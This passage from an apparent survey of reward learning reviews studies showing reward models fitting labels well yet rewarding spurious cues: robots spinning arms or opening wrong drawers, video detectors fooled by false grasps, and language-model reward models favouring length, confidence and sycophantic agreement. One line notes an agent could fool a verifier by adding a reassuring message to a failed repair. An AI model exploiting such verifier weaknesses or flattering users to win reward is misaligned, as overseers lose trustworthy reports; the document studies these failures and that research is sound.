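The comparison included four models. A memoryless baseline predicts a reward for each step separately and adds them up. The other three use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which updates a small memory at every step. The first LSTM model predicts only the return, from the memory at the end of the episode, so its step rewards have to be computed afterwards from the change in predicted return at each step. If the prediction is 2 after step nine and 2.7 after step ten, the reward for step ten is 0.7. The second predicts a reward at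 every step and trains on the sum. The third does the same, but its output layers also receive the features of the current step directly.

On the Key task, the mean squared errors were:

| Model | Error in returns | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless baseline | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, return only | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, summed step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, summed step rewards and direct features | 0.391 | 0.001 |

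The model with the lowest error in returns was hardly better at step rewards than the baseline, which had no information about whether the agent held the key. A developer who could test only against episode-level labels would have chosen this model. But the evidence from the Key task alone is weak. Over ten training runs, the 0.010 had a standard error of 0.008, and the gap in return error between 0.360 and 0.391 was also within the noise.

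Other tasks showed the same pattern. On Timer, the return-only model had a return error of 3.151, compared with 7.313 for the LSTM that summed its step rewards, but its step-reward error was 101.8, compared with 0.263. On Lunar Lander, its return error was about a third of the other model's and its step-reward error was about 13 times as large, although Early and colleagues reported only the best five of ten runs for that task.

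They explain that the return-only model can fit returns more freely because it does not have to build them from step rewards. But training never computes the model's step rewards, so it cannot correct them when they are wrong.

The comparison shows that a model can predict returns well and still assign incorrect step rewards. It does not show that the return-only model had learned a shortcut, because Early and colleagues did not deliberately add a confounder.

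An accidental confounder may have affected even the best Key model. Early and colleagues tested it on a hand-written episode in which the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there. The model's memory gradually drifted into the region that normally meant the agent had the key. They suspect their data selection was responsible, because they had made sure that many episodes included a visit to the treasure with the key but had not done the same for visits without it. Long stays without the key were probably very rare in the training data, so a long stay predicted having the key.

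Lunar Lander also produced a version of the 3 and −2 problem. Its true rewards are never negative, but some models predicted negative rewards for many steps and inflated the positive ones to compensate. Early and colleagues changed the output layer to discourage negative predictions, which immediately improved all the LSTM models. This change required knowledge of the task that the return labels did not provide. Even then, some training runs still had a high return error, and these tended to predict more negative rewards.

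Wrong step rewards don't always harm an agent trained on them. The best Lunar Lander model gave higher rewards in the upper half of the hover zone, though the true reward was the same throughout. Agents trained with this kind of model hovered more successfully than agents trained on the true rewards. Early and colleagues suggest that a craft hovering higher is less likely to drop out of the zone.

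### Rules the architecture should forbid

Under the standard multiple-instance learning (MIL) assumption, adding a harmless instance to a bag cannot change its label. A model that takes the maximum of its instance scores partly guarantees this, since an extra instance can raise the maximum but never lower it. Many other architectures lack this guarantee and can learn to treat the absence of something as a sign of disease.

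Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, tested for this with what they call algorithmic unit tests, after the small checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code. Each test is an artificial dataset in which a forbidden rule works during training and fails afterwards. The basic one works as follows:

1. Every instance is a list of 16 random numbers. All bags contain background instances, whose numbers average 0 and have no effect on the label.
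2. Positive bags also contain between one and four positive instances, whose numbers either average 1 or vary more widely than the background.
3. In training, every negative bag also contains one "poison" instance, with numbers close to −10. It is very easy to recognise and has no effect on the true label.
4. In testing, the poison instance appears in every positive bag instead, and in no negative bag.

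Two rules separate the positive training bags from the negative ones. The intended rule is that a bag is positive if it contains a positive instance. The forbidden rule, which is easier to learn, is that a bag is positive if it contains no poison. In testing, the intended rule still works, but the forbidden rule gives the wrong answer for every bag. A model fails if its AUROC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in testing.

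Raff and Holt trained seven deep learning models on 100,000 bags and tested them on 10,000.

| Model | Training AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (maximum of instance scores) | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL (infers a label for each instance) | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net (final layer sees all instances) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL (transformer) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
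| GNN-MIL (graph neural network) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | 0.495 | 0.488 |

An AUROC of 0 is much worse than guessing, and means that the model ranked every positive bag below every negative one, as it would if it had learned the forbidden rule. Four models did this, including the attention pooling model of Ilse and colleagues. The Hopfield network never learned the training task, so we can't tell from its result which rule it would have learned.

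The attention formula explains this failure. Suppose a bag has ten ordinary instances with raw scores of 0 and a poison instance with a raw score of 6. The poison's attention weight is e⁶/(e⁶ + 10), or about 0.98, so the bag's summary is almost entirely the poison's embedding. The classifier can learn to label that summary negative. When the poison appears in a positive bag, the positive instances share the remaining 2% of the weight with the background, and the classifier still labels the bag negative. Attention weights are always above zero, but that doesn't restrict how the classifier maps the summary to a label.

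Raff and Holt point out that attackers exploit this kind of weakness in security software. In a "good word" attack, someone adds harmless content to a malicious file so that a detector classifies the file as safe. These attacks have worked on commercial antivirus programs. An agent could mislead a verifier in much the same way by adding a reassuring message to a failed repair.

Failing the test shows that a model has learned a forbidden rule, but a model can pass and still break the MIL assumption in some other way. Raff and Holt also tested seven older methods, including SIL, which deliberately ignores the assumption and trains on each instance as if it had its bag's label. SIL passed with a test AUROC of 0.998.

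The results also depend on the rule being tested. In another dataset, a bag was positive only if it contained two different kinds of instance, as in the examples of the beach photograph and the bug that needs changes in two files. On this dataset, attention pooling scored 1.000 in testing and mi-Net scored 0.000. mi-Net takes the maximum of separate instance scores, so it cannot require both kinds to be present, and it fitted other patterns in the training data instead.

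Another test checked whether models merely counted positive instances. Negative bags contained one or two instances of a single kind in training and 35 to 40 in testing. TransMIL scored 1.000, attention pooling 0.477 and GNN-MIL 0.000. None of the deep models did well on all three tests.

The basic test also covers only one kind of shortcut, a harmless instance that appears in negative bags. If pathologists put pen marks only on slides with cancer, the rule "positive if any tile has a pen mark" is consistent with the standard assumption. A model like mi-Net could learn this rule and still pass the basic test. Restricting the architecture can rule out shortcuts based on absence, but it doesn't correct confounded data.

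Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Correlation to Causation*, nevertheless favour max pooling for classifying slides. The 2025 version includes theoretical results showing that, under mild assumptions, max pooling encourages a model to rely on causal factors and ignore those related to bias. The assumptions matter because no pooling rule can tell a tumour from a pen mark that always accompanies it.

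### When absence is a good reason for a reward

The standard assumption doesn't suit every reward model. A proof is correct if none of its steps is wrong, and a software update may deserve a reward because it broke nothing. If "success" is the positive label in such tasks, a reward model that rewards the absence of errors violates the standard assumption but behaves correctly. The poison test can reveal a fault only after someone has decided which label is positive and whether the assumption holds for the task.

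In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a model to find mistakes in mathematical reasoning, using only whether the final answer was right. A bag is a complete solution, and its instances are the solution's beginnings: the first step, the first two steps, and so on. They reverse the labels, so that positive means "contains an error". A solution is then positive if and only if at least one of its beginnings is positive, which is the standard assumption.

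Reversing the labels also changes which shortcuts a maximum-based model can use. When success is the positive label, the model can score an episode as successful because one message contains "fixed". If errors are the positive label instead, that message cannot cancel an error the model has already detected, because a low score at the end doesn't lower the maximum. The model could still learn to react to a phrase that appears mostly in failed attempts, such as "I could not reproduce the bug". Jia and colleagues hypothesize that looking for errors may discourage shortcuts, but they did not plant any cues to test this.

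Their first attempt used the maximum and failed in a different way. The maximum matched the assumption exactly but did not determine how to assign credit. On 1,024 incorrect solutions, the model's average predicted probability of an error stayed near zero until the last step, where it rose sharply. The last instance contains the whole solution, so the model could predict the label from it alone, without locating the mistake. Jia and colleagues argue that attention pooling could fail similarly by putting all its weight on the last instance.

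They replaced it with a weighted average of the error probabilities pₜ:

p̂ = Σₜ wₜpₜ

wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Here p̂ is the predicted probability that the solution contains an error, and the temperature α controls how much extra weight the highest probabilities get. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, p̂ is 0.54 when α = 1 and 0.87 when α = 0.2. The plain average is 0.4 and the maximum is 0.9. Every instance keeps some weight, so the model cannot base its prediction on the last instance alone.

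Even with this formula, training can lock in an early mistake. Suppose α is 0.2, a solution contains an error, and the model gives its two beginnings error probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. To raise p̂, ordinary training raises the 0.6 but lowers the 0.2, even if the mistake was in the first step. The larger probability gets more weight as it grows, which strengthens the original guess. Jia and colleagues prevented this by treating the weights as constants when computing each update, so that both probabilities rise. That improved the average F1 score for locating the first error from 62.46 to 64.31 out of 100. (F1 here combines accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions.)

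They also prove that, if α is small enough, the correct instance labels are the only ones that minimise the expected loss. The proof assumes a limit on how much more often harmless instances can appear in positive bags than in negative ones. A harmless phrase that appears only in failed attempts violates this assumption, so the guarantee does not cover complete confounding. The proof also does not show that training will reach the minimum.

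Episode-level labels can contain a lot of information about individual steps. In a test on questions from 14 fields, including law, physics and psychology, Jia and colleagues' model, trained on episode-level labels, reached an F1 of 46.01 for finding the first error. The same language model reached 49.45 when trained on a label for every step. The episode-level labels in this comparison were unusually accurate, because the researchers derived them from the step labels.

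Real outcome labels are less reliable, because a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. To simulate this, Jia and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct solutions in a different dataset with flawed ones still labelled correct. The F1 score fell only from 64.31 to 61.95.

Applying this approach to coding agents is harder because they often correct their own mistakes. An attempt that contains a wrong edit may still succeed if the agent later undoes it. Jia and colleagues propose removing withdrawn steps before scoring the rest, but they describe this only as a conceptual extension. An attempt can also fail because the agent never changed a second file that needed changing, in which case there is no faulty step for a model to detect.

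## Have reward models for control tasks learned spurious cues?

Raff and Holt built a forbidden rule into their data to see whether models would learn it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) instead looked for wrong rules that nobody had planted, using three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints must bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it must scratch a spot on a person's arm.

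Each task has a reward function written by programmers, which the researchers treated as the true reward. They hid it from the reward model and used it only to produce labels:

1. Train an expert policy on the true reward.
2. Record 324 episodes in which this policy takes random actions with a probability between 0 and 1, so that some episodes are expert and others completely random.
3. Compare every episode with every other, which gives 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 pairs, and label the one with the higher true return as preferred.
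4. Train a small neural network on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, scoring each episode by the sum of its step rewards.
5. Train a new policy on the learned reward by reinforcement learning (trial and error aimed at maximising a reward), and compare it with a policy trained on the true reward.

### Accurate reward models and failing robots

In Reacher, the reward model identified the better of two new episodes 96.6% of the time, but robots trained on it succeeded in only 10.0% of attempts, compared with 82.7% for robots trained on the true reward. The corresponding figures were 97.6%, 60.3% and 99.0% in Feeding, and 92.8%, 1.3% and 97.0% in Itch Scratching.

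A robot can fail because its reward is wrong or because reinforcement learning never finds the behaviour that earns a high reward. To tell these apart, Tien and colleagues took a robot trained on the learned reward and one trained on the true reward, and scored each with both reward functions. In Feeding, the robot trained on the learned reward had a true return of −27, against 129 for the other robot, which fed the patient properly. If reinforcement learning had been the problem, the failing robot should have scored poorly on the learned reward too, but its average learned return was 277, against 124 for the other robot. The learned functions also gave higher returns to the failing robots in Reacher (45.0 against 3.4) and Itch Scratching (16.6 against 10.3).

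Reward misidentification is Tien and colleagues' term for cases where a learned reward has a low test error but leads to poor true performance when an agent optimises it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for models that come to depend on spurious correlations during reward learning. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward itself can be correct. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

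The high test accuracy is weak evidence of a good reward function. Many pairs compare a nearly expert episode with a nearly random one, and a crude reward function can rank those correctly. The test episodes also came from the same procedure as the training episodes, so testing on them could not reveal a spurious cue that was predictive in both sets.

More data of the same kind helped in only one of the three tasks. When the number of pairs rose from 780 to 52,326, success in Feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, but in Itch Scratching it rose only from 0% to 1.3%. In Reacher, success rose from 4% to 10%, while the average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

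The HalfCheetah task is a partial exception. With 780 training pairs, the learned reward scored the poor policy trained on it above the expert, but with 52,326 it scored the expert much higher. The robot still did badly, which suggests that the problem this time was in reinforcement learning. Tien and colleagues attribute the better reward model to the task's simplicity, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model received as an input.

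### Past the mouth and round in circles

The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's mouth and sometimes continued behind the head. Let s be the distance from spoon to mouth in centimetres, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. Leaving out the other terms, the reward should behave like −|s|, which is highest at the mouth. The learned reward behaved more like −s:

| Position of the spoon | s | −\|s\| | −s |
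|---|---|---|---|
| In front of the face | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behind the mouth | −20 | −20 | 20 |

The two formulas differ only behind the mouth, where the training episodes rarely went. Distance to the mouth should affect the reward, so the model used the right feature in the wrong way. The data had the same kind of gap as in the earlier example of correct edits and test runs.

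In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the size of the action. But in the training episodes, high rewards correlated slightly with high angular velocity, and the reward model learned to give a small bonus for speed.

A small bonus can have little effect on a reward model's test accuracy and still ruin a policy trained on it. Suppose the model adds 0.1 per unit of speed. At a speed of 2, an arm gains 0.2 per step, which would rarely change which of two episodes ranks higher. If the arm learns to spin at a speed of 100, it gains 10 per step, which may outweigh the whole reward for reaching the target. The actual reward model correctly ranked an episode with a folded arm below a successful reach, but it strongly favoured folding the arm and spinning.

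The scratching robot kept its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in a circle. Its reward model had put too much weight on the movement of two joints and had failed to distinguish signed from absolute distance. A scratch requires contact at a point far enough from the previous one, without too much force. The model's inputs included all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but more data, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant features did not produce a successful robot. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred.

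### What the gradient maps showed

Tien and colleagues used gradient saliency maps to find the features responsible. They ran an episode from the trained robot through the reward network and calculated, at each step, how much a slight increase in each input would change the predicted reward. They also plotted how widely each input varied during the episode, since an input with a small gradient can still have a large effect on the predicted reward if it takes extreme values.

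In Reacher, the map showed slightly positive gradients for both angular velocities, which varied enormously as the arm spun. It also showed that the learned reward increased with the difference between tip and target along one axis and with torque at one joint, although the true reward penalises torque at both. In Feeding, the gradient for the signed distance stayed nearly constant, whereas with a correct reward it would have reversed as the spoon passed the mouth.

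The researchers could recognise these gradients as mistakes because they knew the true reward function. They had a list marking every input as causal or a distractor, and they had seen the arm spin. A positive gradient for speed is not suspicious in itself and would be correct in HalfCheetah. The maps helped explain a known failure, but the researchers did not test whether someone without the list could have discovered it.

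Retraining without the distractors provides more direct evidence. In Reacher, performance improved greatly when the researchers removed all the distractors, and fell almost linearly with the number they left in. Removing them did not help in Feeding, as we would expect if the main problem there was a misused causal feature.

### Capacity, noise and hidden features

Larger reward networks did not reliably improve the robots' performance. Performance rose steadily with network size only on the Feeding task with the largest dataset. In one comparison, a larger network was closer than a smaller one to the true reward on states like those in its training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states the robot visited during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598).

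Label noise harmed robot performance without lowering the reward models' test accuracy. One simulated judge chose between episodes using Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it made more mistakes when their returns were similar, and it mislabelled less than 3% of pairs. Reward models trained on its labels had test accuracy at least as high as those trained on perfect labels, but robots trained with them performed far worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy also led to worse robot performance than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data.

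Hiding causal features hurt performance even more. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs about the food from the Feeding reward model, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and it succeeded only 4.0% of the time, compared with 97.3% with those inputs. (The 97.3% is much higher than the 60.3% in the main experiment, probably because this comparison used a larger network.) A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time even though its policy could not observe the food either, so the missing information was essential for learning the reward but not for carrying out the task.

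The researchers also tried penalising the robot for behaviour unlike the training episodes, but it exploited errors in the penalty and did even worse. A preliminary trial with new preferences over the robot's own episodes did not remove the problem either.

### A simulated judge and hand-built inputs

The training setup in Tien and colleagues' experiments differs considerably from that of most reward models. A program with access to the true return produced the labels, and the inputs were short lists of measurements such as joint angles and forces. The networks had two to four hidden layers and no pretraining.

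The simulated judge's labels contained no errors, so human inconsistency cannot explain the failures, which strengthens the main result in one respect. But people may judge episodes by criteria that no formula contains, and they make different mistakes from the simulated judges.

The hand-built inputs are a more serious limitation. They gave the network angular velocity as a separate number. A model that takes video as input would have to extract the velocity first, so it might ignore velocity or learn any of the many other cues in the video. Tien and colleagues also had no reward model trained on step labels for comparison, so they cannot say how much the episode-level label contributed.

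In an older example, Christiano and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of non-expert human judges. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the method, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The developers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

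The false grasp in this case fooled the human evaluators first, so a reward model that perfectly reproduced their judgements would also have rewarded it. People nevertheless often cite the case as an example of a reward model learning the wrong thing. In Tien and colleagues' main experiment, by contrast, the robots failed even though every label was correct.

### Reward models that watch video

Recent reward models for robots address the objection about inputs. They take a video of an attempt and an instruction, such as "open the middle drawer", and estimate how well the robot did. Most start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text.

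In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained such models to give each episode a single score from 1 to 5. Their results are more encouraging than those of Tien and colleagues. In three simulated tasks, a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes correlated strongly with the success of the robots trained on it (r = 0.83). On a physical robot, training with their larger model raised success from 5% to 50% in moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% in opening a drawer. Rewards from a human raised it to 75% and 90%.

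The two sets of results are compatible. Lee and colleagues compared versions of a model from different stages of training, including one with no training on the task, so the correlation shows that inaccurate reward models produce worse robots, but not that accurate ones are safe. The researchers also started with robots that had learned from demonstrations and adjusted only the random noise from which the policy generates its actions. This probably leaves less room for a robot to discover a behavior like the spinning arm.

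In one comparison by Lee and colleagues, a model could have used a video's source as a shortcut, much like the hospital signatures in pathology. The training videos came from two sources. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of demonstrations from many robots, contained only successes, so all its videos had a score of 5. RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot setup, also contained failures. A model trained on only these videos had an average error of 0.797 points on RoboArena but 1.450 on the whole benchmark. The full training set also included successful videos that the researchers had cut short or paired with a different instruction, and a model trained on it had an average error of 0.806 on RoboArena and 0.845 on the whole benchmark. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the limited variety of failures in RoboArena. A model that had learned to give a 5 to any video from outside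 RoboArena would show the same pattern, but they did not test for this.

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a physical robot, Lee and colleagues' model often gave the maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. The paper's own model, also called Robometer, learns partly from comparisons between whole episodes. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues cut every video to eight frames so that the model could not use length as a sign of quality. On one task, robots trained with Robometer succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 55% for those trained with Lee and colleagues' model.

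### Opening the wrong drawer

Robometer had a similar fault. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The paper repeated the training with different rewards, including the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the task.

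| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Lee and colleagues' 8B model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen an improvement with all three rewards. The fault also carried over to a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

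The usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem either. On attempts by the original robot, Robometer's AUROC for distinguishing successes from failures was 0.850. For successes against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, hardly better than guessing. The overall figure is a weighted average:

AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-drawer failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

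where λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. There were 72 of these among 424 failures, so λ is 0.17. The AUROC against the other failures was 0.914, which gives 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.85. Most failures were easy to recognise because the robot had made little progress, and they hid the model's weakness on the rest.

Training made wrong-drawer failures more common even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes. Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each episode's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the episode's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When the penalty is strong, any type of outcome with an above-average reward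 becomes more common. The average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. If every attempt received the average score for its outcome type and β were 1, successes would rise from 17.2% to about 23% and wrong-drawer failures from 14.1% to about 18%.

Robometer apparently detected that a drawer had opened but not which drawer was named in the instruction. When the researchers changed the instruction to specify the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

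To test this cue, they moved every object not named in the instruction back to its starting position after each simulated attempt, rendered the video again and had Robometer score the result. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. Rendering the video again without moving the objects did not solve the problem. The movement of the wrong drawer was therefore earning the reward. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers changed the suspected cue and measured the effect on the robot's behaviour.

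In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two starting positions, regardless of which cube it was. When the wrong cube started there, the rate of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% with training. When the researchers swapped the cubes, wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero and success rose above 80%, so a test of only this arrangement would have suggested that the reward model worked.

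These experiments show that the problem remains despite the objection about hand-built inputs, but they do not show that episode-level labels cause it. Both models rewarded the wrong drawer, although Lee and colleagues' model learned from one score per episode and Robometer also learned from progress labels on individual frames.

### Near the goal but not finished

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch with a video model's estimates of progress as the only reward. They compared each model's estimates with the robot's actual progress. When GPT-5 and Gemini models supplied the rewards, most failures had high estimated progress but low true success, because the robots had learned to exploit the models' mistakes. All the models sometimes gave moderate scores to "appearance shortcuts", such as an object close to its goal or lined up with it when the task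 was unfinished.

Schroeder and colleagues' own model, SOLE-R1, learned from both expert and flawed attempts. When they retrained it on only expert videos and some reversed footage, it gave inflated scores to states that merely looked close to the goal, and robots exploited it more often. In expert videos, an object near its goal usually reaches it soon afterwards, so closeness is a good sign of success until a robot learns to stop there. SOLE-R1 had a progress label for every step, so fine-grained labels did not prevent the mistake.

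### Success detectors on unfamiliar data

Success detectors are verifiers that judge only whether a robot's attempt succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5.

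Five of the detectors were general models that developers had fine-tuned to recognise robot failures. All five scored below their base models, though for two the difference was negligible. Guardian, one of these two, scored 0.627 and its base model 0.629. Without the two sources from Guardian's developers, Guardian scored 0.596 and its base model 0.639. Lee and colleagues' 8B model scored 0.619 and its base model 0.675, although fine-tuning had reduced the error on the team's own benchmark from 0.892 to 0.665. The two benchmarks measure different things, but the pattern resembles the drop in accuracy when Howard and colleagues tested pathology models on data from new hospitals.

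Navasardyan and colleagues suggest one possible reason is that developers often create failures artificially, for example by editing a successful recording, so a detector can score well by recognising traces of the editing. This would be a shortcut, but the benchmark does not show which cues the fine-tuned detectors used. Some had a simpler problem, such as RoboFAC-7B, which called almost every attempt a failure. Doing so had given it a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set where 79.7% of the attempts were failures.

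Navasardyan and colleagues also inspected some mistakes by hand and found one that closely resembled the false grasp of 2017. A robot was supposed to pick up grapes, but its gripper never closed. From one camera, the grapes appeared to be between its jaws. The detector classified the attempt as a success, although it had also received two other views that showed the grapes still on the table.

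## Have reward models for language models learned spurious cues?

Developers usually train a chatbot's reward model by asking judges to read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Each choice is an episode-level label, with the whole answer as the episode. Suppose the chosen answer is correct, runs to 300 words, contains a numbered list and opens by praising the question, while the rejected answer is wrong, short and blunt. The judge may have cared only about correctness, but the label doesn't mark any sentence as the reason for the choice.

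Length is the simplest spurious cue that a reward model can learn from such labels. *RRM* (2024) points out that if 80% of winning answers are longer than the losing ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a model with no other information would give the longer answer a bonus b such that σ(b) = 0.8, or b ≈ 1.39. Its average loss would be 0.50, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

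The evidence that real reward models use spurious cues varies in strength. If scores correlate with a cue, the reason may be that better answers tend to have it. Researchers can show that the score responds to the cue itself by changing only the cue in an answer. To show harm, they have to optimise for the scores, by training a language model on them or using them to select answers, and find that the results get worse.

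### Edits to length, confidence and order

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, mostly with controlled edits. Three models from the Skywork series and one from AllenAI were recent and close to the best available. The fifth was an older model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa.

To measure length bias, they used school math problems, where an answer can be made longer and stay correct. For each problem they collected a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words). They then had a language model lengthen the correct answer (to 477 words) and checked how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one.

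| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, long correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa did no better than guessing unless the correct answer was much longer than the incorrect one, so its apparent skill in that case came from length. The four newer models favored shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

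In the next test, the researchers added a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer. A reward model should still score that answer above a confident wrong one, but the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drops ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. A language model trained on such scores could learn to sound certain whether or not it is right.

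Accuracy also depended on the order of options in the question. On the mathematics problems, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option was listed first or last. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the gap was only 1.8 points. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first.

Finally, Fein and colleagues tested for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. They selected questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. With the suggestion added, the reward models favoured the wrong answer in 23.7% to 63.3% of cases, a change that ignorance of the subject cannot explain.

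### Removing a direction from the representation

The standard reward model computes its score from h, the embedding at the last token. Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the space of embeddings that corresponded to each bias, and removed it:

1. Collect embeddings of answers with the cue, such as long correct answers, and of matching answers without it.
2. Subtract the second average from the first and rescale the result to length 1. This gives the direction p.
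3. Replace each new embedding h with

   h′ = h − α(p · h)p

   and compute the score from h′. The strength α is usually 1, which removes everything that lies along p.

If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The reward model needs no retraining, but the method works only if most of the bias lies along one or a few directions.

The intervention largely corrected the length bias. Accuracy on the long correct answers rose by 8 to 19 points in three of the four newer models. The fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, gained 2 points, which was not statistically significant. DeBERTa's accuracy on these answers fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as we would expect if it had been relying on length. The penalty for hedging almost disappeared in all five models, while the bias towards certain positions shrank in only some.

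The method worked less well on sycophancy. In AllenAI's model, removing the direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on MMLU from 50.0% to 36.2%. But on questions that the model got wrong on its own, it also reduced agreement with correct suggestions from 82.6% to 37.2%. On the mathematics problems, agreement with wrong suggestions rose. A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence, so agreement is partly a useful proxy, and this method could not separate useful agreement from harmful agreement.

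Expressed confidence can carry useful information too. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured how well the level that scored highest correlated with whether the reward model had identified the correct answer. Removing the confidence directions at full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B, so the correction removed mostly bias from that model. It lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, where it removed mostly useful information.

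Removing the length direction to correct the length bias raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8% when reward models selected the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. The bias could do more damage when a language model is trained on the scores. Combining several corrections slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

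### The source of the answer

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour the style of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and computed how probable each answer was according to each of ten other-purpose "reference" models. For reference model m, the style measure was

Δₘ = (log-probability per byte under m) − (median of the same quantity under the other nine)

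A high value means that the text is unusually natural for m compared with the other models. Every reward model's scores correlated with this measure for some reference models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. This evidence is purely correlational. A reward model may give higher scores to text that resembles Qwen's because of the style itself, or because answers written in that style are better.

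Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied the source of the data more directly. They trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same preferences, so that each pair of answers was in the training data for 20 models and held out from the other five. The memorisation score of a pair is

CM = (average probability of the correct choice when the pair was in training) − (average when it was held out)

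A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 has a score of 0.3. The researchers then trained a small network to predict these scores from properties of the answers, the raters and the dataset. They used SHAP, an attribution method, to estimate how much each property contributed to each prediction.

In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which model had written each answer. Its average contribution was 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the strength of the rater's preference and 0.20 for length and complexity. The reward models were never told which model wrote an answer, so they must have picked up traces of its identity in the text. When the rater had preferred an answer from a usually unpopular model, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs but only moderately worse on training pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that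 the reward models associate the way each language model writes with the raters' usual opinion of it, and memorise the exceptions.

The other dataset, Community Alignment, contained answers from only one language model, and information about the raters became the second strongest predictor. This was mainly because the reward models did badly on held-out choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people did not differ from the others in their English or their topics, but almost all of them had been recruited in a second wave. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore interpret the result as a sign that the reward models memorised how the dataset's creators had sampled users.

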